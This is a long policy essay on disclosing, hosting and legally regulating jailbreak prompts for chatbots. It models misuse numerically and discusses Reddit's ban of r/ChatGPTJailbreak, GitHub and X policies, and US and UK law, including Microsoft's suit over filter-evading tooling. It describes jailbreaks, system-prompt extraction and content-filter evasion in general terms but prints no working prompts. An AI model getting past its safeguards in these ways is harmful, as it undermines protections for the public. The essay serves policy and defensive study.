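Suppose a researcher keeps a jailbreak private and the vendor takes 60 days to fix it. Meanwhile, other people discover it independently and misuse it twice a day, for a total of 2 × 60 = 120 misuses. If the researcher publishes the prompt instead, people misuse it 50 times a day until the vendor fixes it. Publication does less harm only if the fix then takes less than 120 ÷ 50 = 2.4 days.

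More generally, let *a* be the daily number of misuses while the jailbreak is private, *b* the daily number after publication, and *D* the number of days until a private fix. Publication does less harm if the vendor then fixes the jailbreak in fewer than *aD* ÷ *b* days. In the example, publication increases daily misuse 25-fold, so the vendor has to fix the jailbreak more than 25 times faster.

| Assumption | Misuses if private | Publication does less harm if the fix takes less than |
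|---|---|---|
| Original example | 120 | 2.4 days |
| Independent finders misuse it 20 times a day | 1,200 | 24 days |
| The vendor takes a year to fix it privately | 730 | 14.6 days |
| The vendor fixes a private report in 14 days | 28 | 0.56 days (about 13 hours) |
| The finder publishes only a description, which leads to 5 misuses a day | 120 | 24 days |

At 50 misuses a day after publication, Sangfor's repair time of 16 to 24 hours would fall below the original threshold and allow between 33 and 50 misuses. A repair that took two weeks, as Anthropic's did after the Amazon report, would allow 700. One that took two months, as the fastest companies did with the privacy flaw described in *Whisper Leak*, would allow about 3,000.

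The case for publishing early depends most on how the vendor would respond to a private report. If the vendor would fix the jailbreak in two weeks anyway, the finder has almost no reason to publish early. Publication is slightly less harmful when the vendor would otherwise leave the jailbreak unfixed for a year, provided the publicity gets it fixed within two weeks.

A deadline is often better than either choice, but it helps most when the vendor meets it and is harmful if the vendor ignores it. Suppose the finder reports the jailbreak privately and promises to publish after 30 days. If the vendor meets the deadline, there are at most 60 misuses. If the vendor ignores it and then takes two weeks to respond to publication, there are 60 misuses before publication and 700 after. The total of 760 is slightly more than in a whole year of private misuse.

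The calculation so far assumes that a fix works perfectly. If it stops 99.6% of attacks, as in the best result from Peng and colleagues, 50 misuses a day fall to 0.2, and the threshold over the same 60 days drops only slightly, from 2.4 days to about 2.2. But if attackers modify the prompt and the fix stops 93.6% of attempts, 3.2 misuses a day continue, more than the two a day while the jailbreak was private. Even with an instant fix, publication would then lead to 192 misuses over the 60 days instead of 120.

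Publication does even more harm when the prompt also works on other vendors' models. Suppose it works equally well on three vendors' models, and after publication one vendor fixes it in a day, another in ten days and the third in 60. At 50 misuses a day on each model, the total is 50 × (1 + 10 + 60) = 3,550, compared with 360 if the jailbreak had stayed private on all three for 60 days. The slowest vendor accounts for 3,000 of the misuses, so a finder who considers only how quickly the best-known vendor responds will underestimate the harm.

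Counting misuses also treats them all as equally serious. People who discover a jailbreak themselves may be more skilled than those who copy it, and could do more damage each time. If each private misuse did ten times as much harm, the threshold in the original example would rise from 2.4 days to 24. But a widely copied prompt is more likely to reach the rare person who wants to kill many people. For a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, that risk could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

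For an open-weight model that nobody can fix, there is no threshold. Misuse continues at two a day if researchers keep the prompt private and 50 a day if they publish it, so publishing adds 48 misuses a day, or 17,520 a year. Interest in the prompt would probably fade, and some users might move to a safer model, but no repair will ever offset the added misuse. Publishing only a warning that the model has a serious weakness would be much less harmful. If the warning raised misuse from two to three a day, it would add 365 misuses a year, and companies choosing a model would still learn that they should avoid this one or add their own classifier.

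## Removal by forums, code hosts and prompt-sharing sites

A site that hosts a jailbreak prompt can limit how many people find it. Its moderators usually know less than the model's vendor, because they can't easily tell whether the prompt works or how dangerous the answers are. But the site can act within minutes, and hiding the prompt offers some protection to every model it works on, including those whose vendors never answer reports.

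### The steps open to a host

Hosts have several options between doing nothing and closing a forum. Reddit, for example, can quarantine a subreddit (an individual forum). A quarantined subreddit disappears from Reddit's search results and front page, and anyone who opens it directly sees a warning first, according to *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020). A ban makes the subreddit inaccessible and removes all its earlier posts.

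| Step | Effect on the prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | None | GitHub's default for security research |
| Label it | Readers see a warning | A disclaimer at the top of a code project |
| Restrict it | Fewer people come across it | A Reddit quarantine, or a login requirement on GitHub |
| Remove the post | One copy disappears | Reddit's removal of a deepfake image |
| Close the community | Every post disappears, harmless ones included | Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak |
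| Ban the account | The poster can't use that account to post again | GitHub's power to terminate accounts |

### The closure of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, where more than 229,000 members discussed ways past chatbots' safeguards. According to the technology news site PiunikaWeb, the ban notice cited only a violation of Rule 8, and a user on X complained that Reddit had given no warning. The site describes Rule 8 as usually covering interference with the normal use of Reddit. That description poorly fits most of what such a forum does, because a prompt that gets past ChatGPT's safeguards does not affect Reddit's own systems.

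Some users speculated that Reddit was protecting its data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI. They had no evidence, and Reddit does not appear to have published a fuller explanation.

Sexual deepfakes are another possible reason for the ban. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, summarises a WIRED investigation of a Reddit thread where people exchanged prompts for altering photographs of clothed women with Google's Gemini. After WIRED alerted Reddit, Reddit's safety team removed a request and the resulting image. A spokesperson said the site's rules prohibit nonconsensual intimate media, and that Reddit had banned the subreddit that hosted the thread. Mwende does not name the subreddit. If it was r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the images are a more plausible reason for the ban than the data deals, but they would not explain why the notice cited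 Rule 8.

Reddit has explained earlier bans more clearly. When it closed r/deepfakes in 2018, it told Vice that it had just rewritten its rules on involuntary pornography and on sexual content involving minors. When it banned r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and about 2,000 other subreddits in June 2020, it cited repeated violations of a new content policy (Vanian, 2020, *Reddit bans r/The_Donald as it updates its policies about hate speech*). People who run similar forums can use reasons like these to work out what they may still host, but they can't tell from "Rule 8" whether Reddit now objects to all jailbreak prompts or objected to something particular in this forum.

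### Rules that protect a host's own AI

PiunikaWeb linked the Reddit ban to new terms of service at X and saw what looked like a coordinated effort against jailbreaking. The two measures differ, as X's terms, in force since 15 January 2026, restrict what people do to X's own services, including the chatbot Grok. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* quotes the new clause prohibiting attempts to bypass the platform's controls, "including through 'jailbreaking', 'prompt engineering or injection'". The 2024 terms had no such wording. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company's own summary, mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services".

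A user who jailbreaks Grok on X therefore breaks the terms even without sharing the prompt, but posting a ChatGPT jailbreak on X does not obviously break this clause, because it bypasses none of X's controls. The clause also refers to "prompt engineering", which normally means wording a request carefully to get a better answer, so it makes sense only if the term is limited to prompts meant to defeat a safeguard.

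X's terms cover the use of Grok on X, while its maker's own terms cover use elsewhere, so the same jailbreak can breach different contracts depending on where the user types it. An earlier version of the maker's terms, xAI's *Terms of Service*, banned interference with the service "or its safety systems". Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which carry the company's new name, the company can suspend an account without notice, and the user can appeal by email.

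A company can reasonably set such conditions for its own product and look for violations in its own logs. But these rules do little about prompts already being shared, which people can copy from one site and use on another. A rule against posting jailbreaks of anyone's AI would address sharing directly, though moderators would have to judge prompts for products their company doesn't run. It also creates a conflict of interest for a host that sells a model, because the host has a commercial reason to remove prompts that make its own product look bad and leave up those that do the same to a competitor's. Such a host should apply the same criteria to every model.

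### GitHub's policy on exploits

GitHub has faced a similar problem in software security. In March 2021 a researcher uploaded code showing how to exploit ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. Microsoft had said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were already using the flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code, and The Hacker News' *GitHub Updates Policy to Remove Exploit* (2021) describes widespread criticism of the decision. In April GitHub asked the security community for comments in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), and in June it announced its revised rules in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021).

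The policy now allows "dual-use" content, meaning material that helps both researchers and attackers, and GitHub says it assumes good intentions by those who post it. The policy bans using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as delivering malware. If attackers abuse dual-use content very widely, GitHub may restrict it to disrupt an attack in progress. Usually GitHub requires readers to log in to see the content, and removes it entirely only as a last resort. GitHub contacts the owner where possible, keeps the restriction temporary where feasible and hears appeals. It also recommends that owners add a disclaimer and a contact address, so that people can raise concerns with them before complaining to GitHub.

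A collection of jailbreak prompts would probably count as dual-use, because researchers need such collections to test models. GitHub's conditions for restricting dual-use content are harder to apply to it. An attacker may need GitHub to keep delivering malware to victims, but needs to copy a prompt only once. GitHub also defines technical harm as effects such as physical damage, downtime and data loss. A prompt that gets a model to give instructions for a weapon may cause none of these until long afterwards, if ever.

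GitHub could still remove such a prompt under its general acceptable use policies, which prohibit content that promotes unlawful activities and give the company full discretion over enforcement. It came closest to a position on jailbreaks in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), where it argued that sharing code always has some educational value. It said it wanted to treat deepfake tools much as it treats malware, by banning actively harmful projects and allowing dual-use ones.

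PiunikaWeb also wrote that GitHub was "pulling repositories" of jailbreaks, but named none. No such removal appears to be documented, so it is unclear whether GitHub has removed any jailbreak collections or which of its rules it would use.

### Prompt-sharing sites

A much stricter rule applies at prompt-atlas, a small prompt library for people who train and evaluate models. Under its *Safety Policy*, maintainers reject jailbreaks whose real function is to get answers that break a model's rules, even when the contributor describes them as research. They welcome material for evaluating safety, such as descriptions of what a harmful answer looks like and records of how a prompt fails. They judge a prompt by whether the contributor built it to make models safer or to make harm easier.

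This rule can work for a library whose maintainers review contributions before publishing them. A large site would struggle to apply it, because a safety tester and an attacker may use the same text, and moderators can't tell from the text who will copy it. Some sites also won't want such a rule. JailbreakChat, for example, had no reason to remove jailbreaks that worked.

### What happened after earlier bans

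Nobody appears to have measured what happened after the closure of r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The best available evidence comes from Reddit's bans of forums for harassment, hate speech and conspiracy theories, but the members of those forums had different reasons for gathering than the members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak did.

Bans seem to have worked fairly well within Reddit. After Reddit banned r/FatPeopleHate in 2015, its members commented less and more of them stopped commenting, according to *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018). Reddit kept banning the replacement forums they set up. But *The Great Ban* (2024) cites earlier research in which a considerable share of users moved to other subreddits and doubled their posting there.

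Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that left Reddit for their own websites. r/The_Donald moved after Reddit stopped most members from posting, and r/Incels, a forum for men who described themselves as involuntarily celibate, moved after Reddit banned it. The researchers collected every post and comment for 120 days before and after each move.

| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
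| Users before the move | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| Users after the move | 38,510 (−52%) | 2,270 (−87%) |
| Posts and comments before | 2,954,705 | 358,053 |
| Posts and comments after | 2,670,797 (−10%) | 410,903 (+15%) |

The study's main estimates show larger falls in daily posts, of 55% and 73%. They measure the sudden drop at the time of the move, after allowing for existing trends and leaving out the 15 days on either side. The totals in the table also include later growth, such as a surge on the Trump site after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020, and some days of spam-like posts that the researchers excluded from their estimates. Both sets of figures support the conclusion that far fewer people took part, but the totals show that a smaller group can still post a great deal.

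The daily number of newcomers also fell, by about 30% in the Trump community and by a larger percentage in the incel community. But the Trump community's posts became more toxic by several measures, while the incel community's showed little significant change.

Other communities moved to existing sites. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments in matching communities on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, for 90 days before and after each ban. The total rose from 180 to 46,750 in the counterpart of r/FatPeopleHate, and from 3,727 to 36,051 in the counterpart of r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon forum. Ahmed did not trace individual users, so the counts don't measure how many people came from Reddit.

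PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were filling up with former members of the jailbreaking community and that some people were moving prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gave no figures. The report is plausible, since r/Incels members used Discord to organise their move in 2017. Groups can also re-form quickly. *Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (2026), a study of Italian student protests, describes a replacement for closed Telegram chats that opened within hours and attracted 1,165 users on its first day. The study could not establish whether Telegram itself had closed the original chats.

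### Why a prompt is harder to remove than a community

Unlike a community, which depends on continued participation, a prompt can survive a ban as a single saved copy. If 1% of r/ChatGPTJailbreak's members had saved a particular prompt, about 2,290 people could have reposted it after the ban. The studies of earlier bans measure participation and behavior, so they provide little evidence about whether a short text would survive.

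Removal does more damage to the community around a jailbreak prompt than to the prompt itself. Visitors to a forum learn from votes and comments which prompts still work, and members help one another adapt old prompts to new models. Novices depend on this help more than skilled jailbreakers, who can write their own prompts. Quarantine may therefore achieve part of what a ban does, with fewer drawbacks. Ahmed cites a study in which quarantines substantially reduced recruitment into the affected subreddits but changed existing members' behaviour only slightly.

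Removal can also limit misuse until the vendor has a fix. Suppose again that people misuse a public prompt 50 times a day and the vendor blocks it after 14 days, for a total of 700 misuses. If the host removes the prompt after one day, and copies elsewhere sustain half the misuse, the total falls to 50 + 13 × 25 = 375. If the host takes ten days, the total is 600. If the vendor blocks the prompt on the first day, removing it afterwards prevents almost no misuse.

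Most jailbreak posts probably aren't worth the effort of removing. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations with chatbots, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, and that toxic answers had become less common over time. It suggests that academic research may be the only source of novel, complex jailbreaks, which makes publishing those more hazardous. Simple techniques can still be dangerous, since testers have built universal jailbreaks from simple public ones. But the finding is a reason to judge posts by what they get a model to do, rather than assume that everything on a jailbreak forum is a serious threat.

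### What defenders lose

Before r/ChatGPTJailbreak was banned, the company Pillar Security listed it among five jailbreaking communities worth following and described it as a source of information for researchers as well as enthusiasts. Sangfor and Piet et al. both trained their classifiers on publicly shared jailbreaks. When a community is banned, defenders lose its future posts, and they also lose its archive unless somebody has already saved a copy.

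Banning a community makes the jailbreaks it shares harder for researchers to find, especially if members move to private servers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose to study communities that had moved to public websites partly because a network of private channels would have been harder to study, both technically and ethically. A large vendor can still find many jailbreaks in its own users' conversations. Academics and small companies have no comparable source, so a ban probably affects them more.

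Restrictions on scraping can also hinder monitoring of posts that are still public. According to CryptoSlate, X bars scraping without written consent and sets damages at $15,000 for every million posts that someone views in a day in breach of its terms. The Knight First Amendment Institute said that X's terms "will stifle independent research". GitHub lets researchers collect public, non-personal information if they make the resulting publications free to read. A small team monitoring jailbreaks automatically would therefore face less legal risk on GitHub than on X.

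### A workable removal rule

Given these costs, a host should hide only the most dangerous prompts, but do it quickly. A reasonable rule would require all four of these conditions:

- **The post is usable.** It contains the full prompt, or enough detail for a reader to rebuild it easily.
- **The jailbreak is live.** A tester has confirmed that it still works on at least one model in public use.
- **The harm is grave.** It is a universal jailbreak for CBRN weapons, or gives attackers help of similar severity, such as a cyber jailbreak rated CJS-4.
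- **Hiding it would make a difference.** The prompt is not already so widely available that anyone looking for it would find another copy.

The host will rarely be able to test the second and third conditions itself. After a credible report, it could hide the post for up to 72 hours while a vendor or an independent clearinghouse runs the tests. During that time, it should save a copy and send it to every vendor likely to be affected, so that defenders don't lose the evidence. It should also tell the poster which condition the post appears to meet and let them publish a general description instead.

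If the test confirms the danger, the host could keep the post hidden for 30 days, then restore it unless a new test shows that the jailbreak still works. For an open-weight model that nobody can patch, the host could end up renewing the restriction indefinitely, so it should also check each time whether hiding the post still makes a difference. The poster should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the original decision and get an answer within a week. These periods are a matter of judgement, but without fixed limits a temporary restriction could easily become permanent.

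A vendor that plays down a jailbreak to its finder might exaggerate the danger when asking a host to remove an embarrassing post. The host should therefore require the vendor to submit the severity rating it gave the finder, and should publish how many removal requests each vendor makes.

If a post includes a dangerous answer from a model, such as working instructions for a weapon, the host should remove that answer permanently, because it stays dangerous after the vendor has blocked the prompt. The law may require this anyway. Closing a whole forum makes sense only if its moderators repeatedly restore prompts the host has hidden, and banning an account makes sense only if its owner keeps reposting them after a warning.

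Two imaginary posts show how the rule would work. In one, a user of a large forum posts a complete prompt and screenshots in which a leading chatbot answers detailed questions about biological and chemical weapons. The prompt is a few hours old, and commenters say it worked on their first try. The host hides the post, sends a copy to the vendors and permanently removes the screenshots. One vendor confirms the jailbreak the next day and blocks it two weeks later. If a test on day 30 shows that the prompt no longer works on any major model, the host restores the text. The forum stays open throughout, and the user keeps their account.

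In the other post, a regular member shares an old role-play prompt that once made a chatbot swear and tell crude jokes, and asks why the chatbot's newest version refuses it. The post contains a complete prompt and might meet the first condition, but it fails the second and third, so the host leaves it up. A filter for the word "jailbreak" might have caught both posts, and banning the forum would have removed both.

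## What the law says about sharing jailbreak prompts

A host that hides a jailbreak prompt is usually enforcing its own rules. No American, British or EU statute appears to mention jailbreak prompts, so courts would have to apply laws on hacking, copyright, crime and online platforms. These laws treat four acts differently: writing a prompt, using it on a model, publishing it, and hosting a copy someone else posted. The table covers ordinary jailbreak prompts, which contain no illegal images or weapons instructions.

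| Act | Usual position | What can make it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Lawful | Making it to produce child sexual abuse images, under a British offence that was not in force in August 2026 |
| Using | A breach of the vendor's terms | Using a stolen account, or using the answer to commit a crime |
| Publishing | Lawful | Intending to help someone commit a crime |
| Hosting | Lawful | In the UK and EU, keeping a post up after learning that it is illegal |

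### Writing and using a prompt

Writing a jailbreak prompt in a private document breaks almost no law, but testing it on a model, the only way to find out whether it works, usually breaches the vendor's terms. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit against a group that sold access to Microsoft's AI services, quotes a clause forbidding customers to "work around any technical limitations" in a product. A vendor can close the account and, unless it has promised safe harbour, sue for breach of contract. It would have to prove a loss to win more than a token sum, and a handful of forbidden answers rarely costs a vendor much. The contract also binds only people who accepted it, so somebody who has never opened an account with the vendor does not breach it by copying a prompt from Discord to a blog.

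The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because the offence depends on whether a person may enter that part of a computer system, not on why they enter it. A subscriber who jailbreaks a chatbot seems to be in the same position, because they are allowed to use the service but use it for a purpose the vendor forbids.

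A vendor could reply that its safety classifier restricts access and that the jailbreak bypassed it. This is more convincing when the user obtains something the vendor has stored, such as the hidden instructions called a system prompt. But the model composes an answer about nerve agents on request rather than retrieving it from behind the classifier, and it uses the same software to answer everyone else, so it is hard to say which part of the computer the user has broken into.

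The closest court cases concern system prompts. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, on claims including computer fraud, circumvention and breach of contract. It alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks to extract its trade secrets. These attacks were closer to jailbreaks, since the user was the attacker. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence ended the case that October, after another competitor, Doximity, had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in its existing suit against Doximity. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) reports that Doximity had already asked the judge to dismiss that suit.

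No court appears to have ruled on whether prompts like these break the law. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether a system prompt can still be a trade secret if the model freely reveals it. The judge in OpenEvidence's case against Doximity might avoid deciding whether the prompts were lawful, because OpenEvidence accuses Doximity of posing as a medical professional to gain access. If that made the access unlawful, the prompts entered afterwards would not matter.

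Prosecutors have shown more interest in what people do with a model than in how they prompt it. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has directed them not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and because it concerns security flaws, it may not protect someone who tests a model for dangerous answers. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Anyone who used a jailbroken model for that would be an obvious target, but the order doesn't mention people who only share prompts.

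### Is a jailbreak prompt a circumvention tool?

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act is the existing American law most likely to apply to the act of publishing a jailbreak prompt. Congress added it in 1998 to protect digital locks on films, music and software. Section 1201(a)(1) forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Section 1201(a)(2) forbids offering to the public, or otherwise trafficking in, technology that is primarily designed for such circumvention, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for it. If a jailbreak prompt counted as that kind of technology, a person could break the law by posting it without ever using it.

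A vendor making this argument has to say which copyrighted work the filter protects. The model's answer is a poor candidate because American law gives no copyright in text without a human author. Microsoft has named its own software, including the models that filter content. It argues that people who got past the filters gained access to parts of the software that the system would otherwise have denied them. This argument is weak against an ordinary subscriber, who already has permission to run the software, because the filter only determines which answers the subscriber receives.

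The lock must also control access, which a mere request does not do. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of ignoring its robots.txt files, which websites use to tell automated programs not to copy them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed that claim. law.co.il's *U.S. Courts Step-In to Rule on Digital Copyright* (2025) explains that Judge Sidney Stein held that such files do not effectively control access. A classifier does block answers, which makes it more like SearchGuard, the system that blocks automated scraping of Google's search results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a ruling that treated SearchGuard as an access control and let Reddit's trafficking claim against a scraping company go ahead. But SearchGuard protected posts that people had already written, whereas a classifier blocks text that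 does not exist until the model writes it.

American courts also disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement, and the court in the Reddit case did not settle the question. Where courts require a connection, a vendor would probably lose, because a prompt that draws out advice on malware does not infringe anyone's copyright.

Even a weak claim can be expensive to fight. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* cites two 2026 decisions in which courts found allegations about YouTube's "rolling cipher" sufficient for a section 1201 claim and left the final decision to a later stage. A hobbyist sued this way over a prompt might delete the prompt before a court ruled on the claim.

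In 2024, AI researchers tried to remove this risk through the Copyright Office, which considers exemptions from section 1201 every three years. They asked for one covering research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including their harmful answers. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) cited an open letter, signed by more than 350 researchers and professionals, about the legal risks independent researchers feared. The NTIA, the federal agency the Copyright Office must consult, supported allowing the research.

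The Copyright Office refused the exemption, but partly for a reason that helped the researchers. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official as saying that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, wrote that the problems came from companies' control of their platforms, and suggested that legislators or another agency might be better able to address them. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* also attributes the refusal to too little evidence that section 1201 was deterring anyone.

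The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the decision as confirmation that such research does not violate section 1201. That is a reasonable reading for testers who only type prompts into a model, though a court could disagree with the Office. The decision does not solve the problem Perlmutter identified, because a company can still close a researcher's account. An exemption would have done little for people who publish prompts, since the Office can exempt only the act of circumvention, not trafficking in circumvention tools.

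### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Four months after the Copyright Office's decision, Microsoft was arguing in court that getting past its content filters did violate section 1201. The defendants belong to a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft says it found people in July 2024 generating forbidden images with stolen API keys, which identify paying customers. A program called de3u let people with little skill use these keys to generate images with OpenAI's DALL-E. It was designed to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting prompts, and it reported when the content filter had rejected one, which helped users work out how to get past the filter. The group sold access with detailed instructions, and some users made sexual images of celebrities.

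Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that the court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website connected to the group. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Vietnam and the UK, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft did not name two people in the United States because of possible criminal investigations. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which covers the company's cases up to June 2026, mentions the seizure but no final judgment, and none appears to be public.

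Under section 1201, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million, and the same range again for trafficking. If courts accepted that a prompt was a circumvention tool, amateurs who posted one could face claims they could not pay.

But Microsoft's case is mainly about theft. Three of the users it sued do not seem to have generated anything that broke its content rules, and are defendants because they allegedly used stolen access. Microsoft could have brought most of its claims even without a content filter. The preliminary injunction means the judge thought Microsoft was likely to win on at least one claim, but not necessarily the one about filters. The suit is a useful model for action against businesses that sell jailbreaks with stolen accounts, but it gives AI companies little help against someone who posts a prompt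 on Reddit.

Court filings are usually public, so Microsoft also had to avoid spreading the prompts through its own lawsuit. The company says in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that it left both the prompts and the images out of its filings. Any law that punished publishing such prompts would create the same problem at every trial, and courts would need a routine way to seal the evidence.

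### How American courts treat instructions

A law aimed directly at publishing jailbreak prompts would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects a good deal of speech that helps criminals. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state can punish someone for advocating crime only if they intend to provoke imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. This test is hard to apply to instructions, because a manual can help a murderer without urging anyone to kill. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. Most people who post jailbreaks could truthfully deny that intent.

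*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is closer to a posted jailbreak because it concerned text that does something when a machine receives it. Eric Corley's hacker magazine, *2600*, had posted DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs, and links to other copies. Film studios sued under section 1201(a)(2). The federal appeals court in New York agreed with Corley that computer code is speech, but held that Congress had banned programs like DeCSS for what they do to a DVD, not for any ideas they express. It therefore applied a fairly lenient test, under which a restriction must serve a substantial government interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Corley had to take down the program and the links.

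If a legislature bans a jailbreak prompt to stop people from learning something, courts may well treat the ban as a restriction on content. The ban would then have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive effective means, and few laws survive that. A supporter of the ban could argue that people can use a jailbreak prompt without understanding why it works, just as a film pirate could run DeCSS without reading it. But DeCSS unlocked a film whatever the film was about, while a jailbreak prompt is dangerous because of the information the model then provides.

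The legal scholar Eugene Volokh made the fullest attempt to sort out such cases in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). Volokh starts from the fact that most information useful to criminals is also useful to other people. A description of a security flaw helps the burglar and the locksmith, and courts can rarely tell which of them a writer had in mind. He therefore distrusts rules that depend on the writer's intentions and would protect this kind of speech with three exceptions:

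- The speaker tells one person or a small group, knowing that they are likely to use the information for a crime.
- The information has almost no lawful use, as with somebody else's password.
- The information could cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has lawful uses.

Most jailbreak prompts on public forums would be protected under this scheme. The people who post them don't know who will read them, and the prompts have lawful uses, including training classifiers such as Sangfor's. A private message giving a jailbreak to someone who has described plans for an attack would fall under the exception for small audiences. A universal jailbreak that gave real help with a biological weapon might fall under the exception for extraordinary harm. But Volokh was proposing what the law should be, and the Supreme Court has not adopted that exception.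 In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court refused to create new categories of unprotected speech simply by weighing the value of the speech against its costs.

### Would a ban on posting prompts survive?

If Congress made it a crime to publish any text that gets a language model past its safeguards, the law would cover a role-play prompt that makes a chatbot swear, a jailbreak in the appendix of a research paper and the test set that a company uses to compare vendors. It would also let private companies decide what was criminal. If a vendor told its model to stop giving opinions on elections, publishing a prompt that restored those opinions would immediately become a crime, even though anyone could lawfully express the same opinions.

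A general ban on sharing jailbreak prompts would almost certainly fail in court. The government would cite *Corley* and ask for the lenient test, but it would probably lose even then, because the ban burdens far more speech than it needs to. Under strict scrutiny, the government would also have to explain why less restrictive measures were not enough. For example, vendors can retrain a classifier within days, and hosts can voluntarily hide the worst prompts.

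A narrow ban could follow an existing statute. Since 1999, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) has made it a crime to distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give someone such information knowing that they intend to use it that way. The statute may not cover a jailbreak prompt, because the prompt can omit any mention of weapons and leave the model to supply the information. Congress could extend the law to prompts that draw out such information, with the same requirements of intent or knowledge.

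This version of the amendment would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal immigration law by reading it to cover only people who intentionally solicit or facilitate unlawful acts, and treated such speech as unprotected. But the amendment would apply to very few people. Most accounts in Shen's collection shared only one jailbreak prompt, which looks more like curiosity than a plan to help terrorists. The amendment would be most useful against people like the trainers who reportedly taught Boko Haram, but other laws against supporting terrorists already cover them.

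To reach careless posters, Congress would have to drop the requirement of criminal intent. It might punish anyone who knowingly keeps a prompt online after an independent test shows that it gives real help with mass-casualty weapons. The ban would need to end when the prompt stopped working, and to exempt reports to vendors and exchanges between vetted researchers. Courts might accept this for a handful of prompts, because preventing a plague is as compelling an interest as any. The government would still have to prove that the prompt added something dangerous, that attackers couldn't easily get the same help elsewhere, and that the vendor couldn't block it in time. The last point becomes harder to prove as vendors get faster at blocking known prompts.

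In 1979, a federal judge ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government abandoned the case a few months later, after other publications had printed similar information. The case suggests that a court may be willing to suppress an exceptionally dangerous text, but people can copy a jailbreak prompt in seconds, well before a court could act.

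American hosts have more legal protection than the people who post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from holding hosts liable for what users write, with exceptions that include federal criminal law and intellectual property. A forum that hosted a jailbreak would face little risk from a lawsuit by someone the jailbreak helped to injure. The intellectual property exception might let a vendor bring a section 1201 claim against the forum, but the vendor would first have to show that a prompt is a circumvention tool. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers the deepfakes that Reddit users made with Gemini, but not the prompts used to make them.

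### The British offences on child sexual abuse imagery

British law comes closer to making some prompts illegal in themselves. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (UK Parliament, 2026) received Royal Assent on 29 April. Section 72 will make it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or facilitate their creation. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". The maximum sentence is five years.

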